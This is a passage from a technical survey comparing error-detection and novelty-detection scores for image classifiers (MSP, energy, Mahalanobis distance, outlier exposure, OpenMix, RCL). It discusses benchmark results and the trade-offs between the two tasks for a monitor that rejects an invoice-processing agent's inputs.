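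The brightness figures show how this happens. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of original images and images brightened by two steps. The classifier mislabels 6.3 percent of the originals and 44.8 percent of the brightened images. A perfect novelty detector rejects all the brightened images and none of the originals, so it catches 88 percent of the errors. But the classifier labelled 55 percent of the rejected images correctly.

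Recall also depends on how common novel inputs are. If a model is wrong on 7.5 percent of familiar inputs and on every novel one, a perfect novelty detector catches 93 percent of the errors when half of all inputs are novel. When only one in ten is novel, 1,000 inputs produce 100 errors on novel inputs and about 68 on familiar ones, so recall drops to 60 percent. Such a detector would therefore catch a much smaller share of errors at a company that receives mostly routine invoices than on a benchmark with many novel inputs.

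Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, and versions of MSP and energy that first cap unusually large feature values with a method called ReAct. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box that contains the training features and rejects any input outside it. They used a statistical test on each pair of monitors to check whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

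Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for wrong outputs, but not for novel inputs. ReAct also helped most clearly with wrong outputs. A developer who chose a monitor by its novelty results could therefore pick one that is worse at catching wrong outputs. The results overstate how well most of the monitors would perform in use, because all except Outside-the-Box used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test itself. A developer would have to set the threshold without knowing which outputs are wrong.

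The difference in goals also affects which data to fit a monitor to. Developers usually fit a novelty detector to all the training data, including the few examples that the model gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, so including them stretched the detector's boxes. When Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to correctly classified images, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68, although the statistical test detected a slight loss. The gain is small, but it requires only a list of the examples that the model got wrong.

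### Which inputs a monitor should reject

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), turned a similar idea into a rule for scoring any test, under which a monitor should reject an input exactly when the deployed classifier gets it wrong. This settles the disagreement over changed conditions case by case. If a robust classifier recognises a sketch of a dog, the monitor should accept the sketch, but if a weaker one calls it a cat, the monitor should reject it. The earlier conventions of rejecting or accepting every input under changed conditions are special cases of this rule, in which the classifier always fails on such inputs or never does.

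The rule also changes the threshold. A standard novelty test sets it to accept 95 percent of all familiar inputs, errors included. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95 percent of the familiar inputs that the classifier gets right. Errors tend to score lower than right answers, so the threshold can be higher and reject more novel inputs without rejecting more right answers. In the ten-document example, document 10, the invoice with the wrong supplier, would no longer have to pass, and the threshold would rise from 0.52 to 0.66, which is still too low to reject the customs declaration, which scored 0.74.

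Averly and Chao tested detectors on a range of ImageNet classifiers and found that none was best for all three kinds of failure: unknown classes, errors on familiar images and errors under changed conditions. MSP did well on both kinds of error and often beat newer methods. Errors under changed conditions were easier to detect when the classifier was more accurate under those conditions.

Their rule still counts every answer on an unknown class as wrong, which can be too strict. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) showed ImageNet photographs to a classifier trained to recognise scenes. It labelled a picture from the class "alp" as a mountain and one from "mountain tent" as a campsite. Neither ImageNet class is on the classifier's list, but most users would accept both answers. Benign novelty can therefore occur even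 with unknown classes, and a test that compares only class names will count it as failure.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) covers more methods and more kinds of failure than the other 2022 paper. It compares scores from four research fields in a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which uses six image datasets, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and microscope images of tissue. The classifiers tested are convolutional networks, the long-standing design for images, and vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design. The ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet.

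Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the kinds of shift with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A new image may show a breed of ape missing from the training data, which is a new subtype of a known class. The image may be corrupted, and the benchmark includes 15 types of corruption at five strengths. It may also belong to an unknown class, either near the known classes, such as a meerkat, or far from them, such as a house number. Each test set contains either one of these shifts or only familiar images.

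The methods include MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, Mahalanobis distance (for the ViT only), ConfidNet and two other scores that a network learns during training. Several also have a Monte Carlo dropout version, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the results.

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as the main measure because some of these methods change the classifier as well as the score. When the classifier changes, AUROC for error detection compares methods on different sets of errors, and a method that adds obvious errors can look better. AURC avoids this because every accepted error raises it. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than MSP with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. MSP with dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with a slight lead on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and a clearer one on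 CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7).

No method beat the MSP baseline across all types of failure. For both classifiers, MSP with or without dropout was the best or close to the best on familiar images and on every shift except unknown classes. Some methods did better than MSP on individual tests but not on others. For example, Deep Gamblers' learned score had an AURC of 4.08 on familiar tissue images, compared with 10.1 for plain MSP (lower is better). On tissue images from a shifted distribution, its AURC was 218, compared with 143 for MSP.

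Unknown classes were the exception. The table compares two scores on the same ViT, trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | AURC of MSP | AURC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Near unknown classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 219 |
| Far unknown classes (TinyImageNet) | 255 | 222 |
| Far unknown classes (house numbers) | 456 | 470 |

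Lower AURC is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable, because the classifier gets every image from an unknown class wrong, which raises the AURC of any score. Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP in two of the three tests with unknown classes and worse in all the other tests. Results for near novelty were also mixed on other datasets. Mahalanobis distance had a lower AURC than MSP on digits left out of training (124 against 147) but a higher one on animal species left out of training (360 against 267).

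A similar trade-off appeared with the convolutional network. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit cut AURC from 321 to 270 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and TinyImageNet was the novel data, but raised it from 70.2 to 87.6 on familiar images alone.

In the tests with unknown classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the results would reflect only novelty. A score could therefore rank first in these tests even if it missed errors on familiar images. FD-Shifts shows which score suits each kind of failure, but it doesn't measure how well a monitor would perform when both kinds occur together.

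Rounding had put MSP at a disadvantage in earlier work. At the usual 32-bit precision, softmax rounded the top probability to exactly 1 for 82 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that the ViT classified, and a monitor can't rank images that all score 1. When Jaeger and colleagues used 64 bits, the AUROC of MSP for errors rose from 86 to 95 percent. Earlier studies in which a ViT's MSP lost to another score may therefore have underrated MSP. FD-Shifts uses 64 bits.

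The second concerns the idea of using aleatoric uncertainty to find errors and epistemic uncertainty to find novel inputs. Jaeger and colleagues computed both from the 50 dropout runs. The aleatoric score was generally better on familiar images, as expected, but the epistemic score had no general advantage under distribution shift. For animal species left out of training, the epistemic score did worse, with an AURC of 218 compared with 175 for the aleatoric score. The test used only one way of estimating the two uncertainties, and an ensemble of separately trained networks might separate them better.

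Recalcati and colleagues later found an even sharper contrast on their scene classifier. One of their detectors, OODL, takes features from a layer of the classifier and trains a separate model to recognise the region that familiar images occupy. These are its AUROC figures alongside those of two simpler scores:

| Task | OODL | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: house numbers | 99.8% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
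| Novelty: ImageNet objects | 71.3% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Errors on familiar scenes | 47.2% | 77.7% | 70.8% |

OODL was almost perfect at recognising house numbers as novel, but slightly worse than random guessing when used to find the classifier's errors. The maximum logit fell between OODL and MSP on all three tests. A developer could not have told from the house-number result alone that OODL was useless for catching errors.

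### Where the two tasks overlap

*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) measures how well four novelty detectors separate novel images from CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got right, and from those it got wrong. FPR95, for which lower is better, was between 11 and 37 percent for the correctly classified images and between 39 and 85 percent for the misclassified ones. The detectors raised false alarms more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which suggests that the two tasks have something in common. Many of the detectors' false alarms would be correct for a monitor that must catch both errors and novel situations.

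LeVine and colleagues' own detector, AbeT, uses this overlap. During training, the network learns to lower its confidence on examples it gets wrong. The researchers found evidence that it then treats novel inputs like those errors, although it was trained without any novel inputs. This works only while the network still makes errors on the training data. In one test, the familiar images were handwritten digits and the novel ones were textures. After three passes through the training data, the network classified 88 percent of the training digits correctly and AbeT had an AUROC of 95.5 percent. After eight passes, training accuracy was 98 percent and the AUROC had fallen to 7.9 percent, which means AbeT usually ranked textures as more familiar than digits.

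Error detection and novelty detection are also linked when conditions change, because a model tends to make more errors as inputs move away from its training data. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested whether novelty scores could predict these errors. In one of their 32 tasks, a classifier learned from art, photographs and sketches and then had to label cartoons. Across the tasks, accuracy typically fell as the novelty score rose, so rejecting the most unusual inputs made the remaining answers more reliable. In some tasks, however, this meant rejecting too many inputs for too small a gain.

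Feature-based and logit-based scores were both competitive when the new images contained only known classes. Feature-based scores were best when unknown classes also appeared. In FD-Shifts, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based score, performed much worse than MSP on new subtypes and corrupted images. The studies used different shifts and different feature-based scores, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new application.

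Models that are better at detecting their own errors also tend to be better at detecting novel classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers, mainly with MSP as the score. For each model, they sorted novel classes from a larger version of ImageNet into eleven levels of difficulty, based on how confident the model was about them. Some classes were hard for nearly all the models. For example, every model labelled more than half of the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that looks almost the same.

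Galil and colleagues then compared each model's AUROC for detecting novel classes with its AUROC for detecting errors on familiar images. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.4 and 0.5. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, it was between 0.54 and 0.77, depending on the difficulty level. A model that was good at one task was more likely to be good at the other, though there were many exceptions.

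This does not contradict FD-Shifts. Galil and colleagues changed the model and kept the same score, while the trade-offs in FD-Shifts appear when the score changes and the model stays the same. Suppose the wholesaler is choosing between two document classifiers. With MSP, model A has an AUROC of 80 percent for errors and 75 percent for novelty, and model B has 86 and 82 percent. Switching from A to B improves both. If the wholesaler then replaces B's MSP with a feature score that reaches 65 percent for errors and 90 percent for novelty, novelty detection improves but error detection gets worse. A better model can make a single score more useful for both tasks, but the best score for one task may not be the best for the other.

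Galil and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, using the similarity between an image and the name of its best-matching class as the score. The best version of CLIP detected novel classes better than 96 percent of the other models, but it was worse than other models at ranking its own errors. Applying softmax to the similarities, or training a new last layer, greatly improved the ranking of errors but made novelty detection mediocre. CLIP's advantage in detecting novel classes also shrank as those classes got harder to detect, and at the hardest level CLIP was below the median.

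### What newer comparisons confirm and change

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, extended the FD-Shifts approach to 22 scores, including many published after 2022. They divided novel datasets into near, mid and far by measuring their distance from the familiar data with CLIP. Instead of naming one winner, they identified the group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best. These scores appeared most often in the leading groups:

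| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | MSP, a form of entropy, learned confidence | MSP, a form of entropy |
| Near novelty | Energy, maximum logit | No single type |
| Mid novelty | Similarity to class averages, distance to class boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far novelty | Similarity to class averages, distance to class boundaries, similarity to nearest neighbours | Residual and ViM, among others |

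Reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reproduce an input's features, so it is closely related to the residual in ViM.

The study confirms the main result of FD-Shifts: simple scores based on probabilities are still best at catching errors, and other scores are better at catching unknown classes. It also shows that no single score is best for all novelty detection. The leading scores changed as the novel images became less like the familiar ones, and they changed differently on the convolutional network and the ViT. The usual division of novel images into near and far can hide these changes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, eight scores tied for far novelty on the ViT under that division, while a division into near, mid and far left one clear leader for mid novelty and two for far.

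Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which novelty scores would suit a new model without testing it on novel data. They used eight measurements of the model's features, such as how tightly the examples of each class cluster together. A predictor fitted to one convolutional network produced a shortlist of about eight scores for another. The best score on the shortlist closed between 55 and 80 percent of the gap between the best single score used throughout and the best of all 22. This comparison favours the shortlist, since a developer would still have to find the best score on it. Random shortlists of the same size did worse on this network, but about as well as the predictor on ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs.

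In January 2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared both tasks directly on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. Its results qualify Galil and colleagues' finding that accuracy had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.73 with novelty detection at most levels of difficulty. In the newer study, the correlation was 0.38 among models less accurate than the standard version and −0.08 among those at least as accurate. Galil and colleagues compared many network designs and sizes, while the newer study varied only the training. Choosing a better network may therefore help with novelty detection even though training the same network to higher accuracy does not.

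The study reports detailed AUROC figures for MSP, a nearest-neighbour score and GRAM, which compares an image's statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images.

| Score | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Novel images from familiar ones classified correctly | Novel images from familiar ones classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
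| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM had the second-best average rank for novelty detection among the 21 detectors, but it was no better than guessing at finding errors. MSP was among the weaker novelty detectors. The last two columns show that GRAM's advantage over MSP arises because MSP gives low scores to many familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, which loses it points in a standard novelty test.

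A monitor for both kinds of failure should reject those errors anyway, so only the first two columns matter, and MSP is ahead in both. A developer who replaced MSP with GRAM because of GRAM's novelty ranking would lose all ability to detect errors and be no better at separating novel images from right answers. But other scores outperformed MSP in novelty tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who also left out the classifier's errors. On those datasets, a developer who relied on MSP alone would have missed some novel images that another score could catch.

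## Why better novelty detection can weaken error detection

A novelty score can beat MSP in a standard test without ranking any novel input lower. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains how by dividing inputs into three groups: familiar inputs the model gets right, familiar inputs it gets wrong, and novel inputs from unknown classes. Novelty detection counts the first two groups as good cases, while failure detection counts only the first.

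A new score can therefore improve novelty detection in two ways. It can lower the scores of novel inputs relative to those of right answers, which also helps failure detection. Or it can raise the scores of errors on familiar inputs towards those of right answers. Fewer familiar inputs then score as low as the novel ones, but the errors become harder to catch.

The ten-document example shows the second case. Suppose a new score gives document 10, the invoice with the wrong supplier, 0.96 instead of 0.52 and leaves the other nine scores unchanged. The AUROC figures become:

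| Task | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | 69% | 81% |
| Error detection | 58% | 25% |
| Failure detection | 67% | 43% |

The customs declaration and the new supplier's invoice have the same scores as before. Novelty detection improved only because a familiar document that the agent handled incorrectly moved from below them to above them in the ranking.

### Energy on ImageNet-200

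Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in a ResNet-50 network trained on 200 of the ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection as novel inputs. Energy did better than MSP in the standard novelty test. When they compared the novel photographs only with images the network had classified correctly, the advantage almost disappeared. FPR95 was 31.7 percent for energy and 33.2 percent for MSP, and the AUROC was practically the same. Energy was much worse at separating errors from right answers. The table gives AUROC figures, with right answers as the good cases throughout:

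| Score | Errors | iNaturalist | Near unknown classes | Average of nine novel sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 94.1% | 82.0% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

MSP approximates the probability that the answer is right, so any score that departs from the softmax probabilities loses some information about errors. This is why the energy score ranked the invoice resembling a reminder, which the agent was likely to get wrong, as more familiar than the routine one.

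Some of the gains on other novel sets were real. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of right answers, MSP accepted 57 percent of random-noise images and ViM only 0.3 percent. Whether such gains are worth the loss in error detection depends on the inputs the monitor will receive. The AUROC for failure detection is an average of the AUROCs for errors and for novel inputs, weighted by how common each is. By the averages in the table, energy overtakes MSP only when novel inputs make up about 89 percent of everything the monitor should reject. Because the network misclassified 19 percent of familiar images, reaching that share would take about three novel images for every two familiar ones. A wholesaler that receives mostly routine invoices would see far fewer novel inputs than that, although switching from MSP to energy could still be justified if each accepted novel document did enough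 harm.

### Outlier exposure

Energy and MSP are two ways to read the same trained network. Training a network to detect novelty can also weaken error detection, as Zhu and colleagues showed in *OpenMix* with outlier exposure, the method that adds outside images to the training set. It minimises

E[−log p_y(x)] + λ E[KL(U ‖ p(x̃))]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on familiar examples x, where p_y is the probability of the true class. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, applies to outside examples x̃. Its KL divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability. If the invoice agent's classifier gives an outside page probabilities of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, the divergence is 1.62. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it falls to 0.07, and with three equal probabilities it is zero.

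Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds of network with and without this second term, using 300,000 outside images that contained none of the CIFAR classes. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut the average FPR95 for novel images from 51.7 to 5.3 percent. But more errors went undetected on all three networks. The FPR95 for errors rose from 43.3 to 46.9 percent on ResNet110, from 30.2 to 38.8 percent on a wide residual network and from 38.6 to 45.9 percent on DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 5 to 8 points. The AUROC for errors hardly changed on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, so the harm on those two was mainly around the strict threshold that FPR95 uses.

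To explain the damage, they measured how tightly the examples of each class cluster in feature space. Their measure, feature space uniformity, is

average distance between examples of the same class ÷ average distance between class averages

If examples of the same class are on average 4 units apart and the class averages are 10 units apart, the measure is 4/10, or 0.4. Halving the distances within classes reduces it to 0.2. Outlier exposure lowered this measure. Tighter classes leave more empty space between them, where novel inputs can stand out. But a misclassified input usually lies close to examples of the wrong class, and tightening that class brings it closer. Tightening classes also removes differences between easy and hard examples that a confidence score could have used.

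Outlier exposure also lowered the network's average confidence on right answers. Confidence on errors did not fall as far in these experiments, so the confidence scores for right answers and errors overlapped more than before. *AOE* (2026) gives a related analysis, in which uniform labels for outside examples shrink the differences between the model's predictions for the familiar classes. To counter this, it replaces the uniform labels with the model's own predictions on those examples, softened by a learned amount.

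The next table compares the AUROC of several methods tested in *OpenMix* with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the top probability. LogitNorm is a training method that keeps the overall size of the logits constant.

| Method | Errors | Novel images, average of six sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Maximum logit | 85.0% | 91.1% |
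| Energy | 84.7% | 91.2% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| LogitNorm | 88.8% | 94.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenMix | 92.1% | 93.2% |

MSP, maximum logit, energy and ODIN all use the same network, so their error-detection figures are comparable. ODIN gained about 1 point on novelty detection but lost more than 10 on error detection. Outlier exposure had a much better trade-off between the two. The other three methods each train a new network, so small differences in their error-detection figures mean little.

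The conflict can appear even without training on outside images. Li and colleagues, in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Compared with ordinary training, CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of handwritten digits as novel, but it worsened AURC on familiar images.

### How OpenMix changes the training

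OpenMix keeps the outside images but changes what the network learns from them. It adds an extra class for rejected inputs, so the network no longer has to spread its probability evenly over the familiar classes. It also blends each outside image with a familiar one:

x_mix = m x + (1 − m) x̃

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. The label is a blend in the same proportions. An image that is 70 percent cat photograph and 30 percent outside picture has a label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for the reject class. Training adds the cross-entropy loss on these blends to the usual loss. In use, the classifier ignores the reject class and takes MSP over the familiar classes as its score.

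The blends fill regions of feature space that ordinary training leaves almost empty. Zhu and colleagues argue that errors tend to lie closer to these regions than unmodified outside images do, so training on the blends lowers the network's confidence where errors are likely. The classes also became less compact than under ordinary training. This fits their explanation of why outlier exposure fails, but it doesn't prove that compactness was the cause.

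Error detection improved only when the two changes were combined. On CIFAR-10, ResNet110 had an AURC (lower is better) of 9.52 with ordinary training and 9.55 with the reject class alone. Blending alone, with uniform labels in place of the reject class, raised it to 12.38. Using both changes lowered it to 6.31.

OpenMix helped the wide residual network most, improving both tasks at once. On CIFAR-10, the network's FPR95 fell from 30.2 to 22.1 percent for errors and from 40.8 to 16.9 percent for novel images, while its accuracy rose from 95.9 to 97.2 percent. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 for errors fell by less than 2 points on each network. AURC on ResNet110 improved more, from 89.1 to 73.8, but RegMixup, which blends only familiar images, reached 75.8. Much of that improvement therefore came from better accuracy or from blending in general.

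Outlier exposure was still much better than OpenMix at detecting novel images. On the wide residual network, it missed only 3.5 percent of them, about a fifth as many as OpenMix. A developer concerned only with unknown classes would still choose outlier exposure.

### Training for both tasks

A more direct approach is to train one network on an objective for errors and an objective for novelty. In *RCL*, Zhu and colleagues combined LogitNorm with the correctness ranking loss of Moon and colleagues, which teaches a network to be more confident on examples that it has classified correctly more often. LogitNorm replaces the logits f in the cross-entropy loss with

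f / (τ‖f‖)

where ‖f‖ is the length of the list of logits, treated as a vector, and τ is a constant. Doubling every logit then has no effect, so the network can't lower its loss simply by making all its logits larger.

The paper's text says that joint training made error detection worse than ordinary training did, but its main table shows joint training doing better than ordinary training and worse than the ranking loss alone. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for errors was 90.4 percent with ordinary training, 93.6 percent with the ranking loss and 91.5 percent with both losses. On CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 84.8, 86.9 and 86.0 percent. A separate figure covers nine values of τ on CIFAR-100, and the text describes error detection as worse than the baseline at all of them. One of those values is 0.04, the value used for the table, so the table and the description cannot both be right. The table does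 support the smaller claim that adding LogitNorm reduced the ranking loss's advantage.

The appendix has clearer evidence of a conflict. Zhu and colleagues combined LogitNorm with FMFP, an error-detection method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. On CIFAR-100, adding LogitNorm raised the AUROC for novelty from 72.9 to 84.1 percent but lowered the AUROC for errors from 86.9 to 73.2 percent, well below the result of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it lowered both figures.

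Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to a change in how right answers, novel images and errors rank by confidence. With ordinary training, the ranking loss or FMFP, average confidence in the CIFAR-100 experiments was highest on right answers, lower on novel images and lowest on errors. With LogitNorm or outlier exposure, it was still highest on right answers but lower on novel images than on errors. This change of order alone cannot explain why error detection gets worse, because a failure detector should reject both errors and novel images, whichever has lower confidence. Error detection gets worse only if the confidence of errors also overlaps more with that of right answers.

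Zhu and colleagues got better results by training with the ranking loss first and switching to LogitNorm partway through. For some switching points, error detection and novelty detection were both better than with ordinary training. But a developer can't easily know the best time to switch, and novelty detection stayed well below what LogitNorm achieves alone.

The full method, Reliable Continual Learning (RCL), has three steps:

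1. It trains a network for error detection, with the ranking loss or FMFP.
2. It fine-tunes the network with LogitNorm for ten more passes through the data. A penalty discourages changes to the weights, with the largest penalties on those that most affect the network's original predictions.
3. It averages the weights of the original network and of the networks saved after each pass.

These are the AUROC figures for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. The failure-detection test contains equal numbers of errors and novel images.

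| Method | Errors | Novelty | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 84.8% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary training, energy | 77.9% | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| LogitNorm | 79.4% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| Ranking loss | 86.9% | 72.0% | 84.2% |
| Ranking loss, then RCL | 86.1% | 81.0% | 87.7% |

RCL lost less than 1 point on errors and gained 9 on novelty. Fine-tuning without the penalty or the averaging reached 84.0 percent on novelty but fell to 84.5 percent on errors, losing all the benefit of the ranking loss. Training for novelty before errors, instead of after, lowered the AUROC for failures from 87.7 percent to 85.6.

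The advantage was smaller on larger images. In a test on ImageNet-200 in Zhu and colleagues' appendix, RCL kept the AUROC for errors at about 90 percent, level with ordinary training, and raised the AUROC for novelty from 86.3 to 87.9 percent. LogitNorm had a lower AUROC for errors, 86.9 percent, but a higher one for novelty, 91.8 percent, and for failures, 94.1 percent against RCL's 92.6. The test again had as many novel images as errors, which favours a strong novelty detector.

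*TrustLoRA* (2025) uses low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing network, to store what the model learns about failures. A developer can then adjust the balance between detecting errors under changed conditions and detecting unknown classes without retraining the whole model.

### Novelty detection and accuracy under changed conditions

Training for novelty detection can also make the model less accurate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then added random noise to the test images. Compared with ordinary training, outlier exposure reduced FPR95 for novel images from 42.0 to 6.6 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on the noisy images from 87.4 to 72.6 percent. Accuracy on the clean images stayed at about 96 percent, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed this loss.

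For the wholesaler, such a model would flag more credit notes but misread more invoices from new suppliers. A new layout and an unknown type of document can look alike to the model, and training it to be uncertain about one may make it uncertain about the other. Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss under changed conditions:

loss ≥ C − √2 E[L − log K]^½ − 2d

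L is the outlier-exposure loss on unknown classes, written as a cross-entropy, and K is the number of known classes. L reaches its minimum, log K, when the model gives every class the same probability. The bound rises as L approaches this minimum. The distance d measures how differently models of the given type can behave on unknown classes and on known classes under changed conditions. C is a constant that depends on the type of model and the data.

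The bound is informative only when d is small. If the unknown classes look nothing like the changed conditions, d is large and the bound may fall below zero, where it rules nothing out. The bound also applies to loss rather than accuracy. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each has a high loss but still answers correctly. The bound therefore explains why accuracy might fall, but it doesn't prove that accuracy must fall.

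The experiments suggest that the trade-off depends on the strength of the training. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of an energy-based loss that teaches the network to give outside images higher energy than familiar ones. The smallest weight cut FPR95 for novel images from 20.6 to 14.7 percent without raising the error rate on noisy images, which stayed at about 9.5 percent. The largest weight cut FPR95 to 6.1 percent but raised the error rate to 24.4 percent. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure lowered accuracy under noise by only 0.1 points, but it also improved FPR95 by less than 5 points.

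Their own method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, avoids the loss of accuracy by giving the model a second way to represent uncertainty. The network outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a distribution over possible predictions. Outputs of 8, 1 and 1 give the classes the same average probabilities as outputs of 80, 10 and 10, namely 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the smaller outputs give a much wider spread around that average. The method widens the spread on outside images while keeping the average prediction close to what it was before fine-tuning.

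On CIFAR-10, this gave 88.0 percent accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 5.9 percent for novel ones, matching outlier exposure on novelty detection without its loss of accuracy. It also avoided that loss on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. But the main tests measure accuracy and novelty detection, so they don't show whether the remaining errors became easier or harder to catch.

Tightly clustered classes may also contribute to this conflict. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues that controlled how closely each class's examples clustered around their average. Tighter clustering improved novelty detection but made the model generalise less well to shifted data.

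### Larger pretrained models

Much of the evidence for these conflicts comes from experiments on small images, with networks trained from scratch. More recent tests on larger models suggest that the conflict between scores persists in stronger models. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* tested familiar and novel images together and measured AURC. DeiT-B is a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

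| Model and familiar data | Novel images | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 203 | 206 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 368 | 346 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 241 | 356 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 98 | 214 |

Lower figures are better within each row. Energy was competitive on the small network but far worse than MSP on the larger one. The models differ in architecture, data and training as well as size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the change.

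Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested fine-tuned vision transformers, whose classes were much less compact than those of the convolutional networks they tested. The best score for detecting errors still usually differed from the best score for detecting novelty. Compact classes may explain some of the damage from training, but they can't be the whole reason that the best score for one task is a poor choice for the other.

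Special training seems to help less when a model is already pretrained. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and found that LogitNorm did not improve its novelty detection. A version of RCL with FMFP and outlier exposure raised the AUROC for failures only from 92.7 to 93.1 percent. Li and colleagues found that on DINOv3, a larger pretrained transformer, the training recipe SURE+ lowered the AURC of MSP from 168 to 156 with near novelty and from 48 to 38 with far novelty. Some of this gain came from a 1.6-point rise in accuracy.

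Large pretrained models may also remove the need to retrain the classifier for novelty. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, detected novel inputs using features from pretrained language and vision models, without changing the models or using class labels. Detection improved as the features got better. The performance gap between local detectors, which compare an input with its neighbours, and global ones, which compare it with the data as a whole, disappeared at the largest scales.

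### Whether the trade-off is necessary

The definitions of error detection and novelty detection don't force a trade-off. A score that ranked all correct answers first, then all errors, then all novel inputs would reach an AUROC of 100 percent on both tasks. If the model were wrong on every novel input, the score would be perfect for failure detection too. LogitNorm and outlier exposure produce this order on average, but the groups' scores still overlap.

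When an agent handles a novel situation correctly, a novelty detector should raise an alarm but a failure detector should not. No single score can rank such situations correctly for both purposes, however good the model is. A monitor that aims to prevent failures should therefore give up some novelty detection in these cases.

The conflict between detecting errors and detecting unknown classes comes from particular scores and losses. OpenMix and RCL both improved on ordinary training at both tasks, which would be impossible if better novelty detection always weakened error detection. However, outlier exposure still detected more novel images than OpenMix, and RCL usually lost a little of the error detection it started with. A developer who starts from an ordinary classifier can therefore improve both, but choosing among the best available methods still involves a trade-off.

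Part of the remaining problem may come from using the same weights to detect both errors and novelty. When Zhu and colleagues replaced RCL's weight penalty with a method that adds new parameters to the network, the AUROC for failures on CIFAR-100 rose from 87.7 to 89.7 percent. The results of Barkley and colleagues suggest that a separate pretrained model could detect novelty, which would leave the classifier and its MSP unchanged. The wholesaler's monitor would then have one score for misread invoices and another for unfamiliar documents, and would need a rule for combining them into a single decision.

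## The best possible rejection rule and what it needs to know

If the wholesaler knew exactly how likely the agent was to get each document wrong, and how common documents like it were among familiar and novel inputs, the seriousness of each kind of mistake would determine the best rule for combining these facts. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived this rule for classifiers in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*.

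### From costs to a rule

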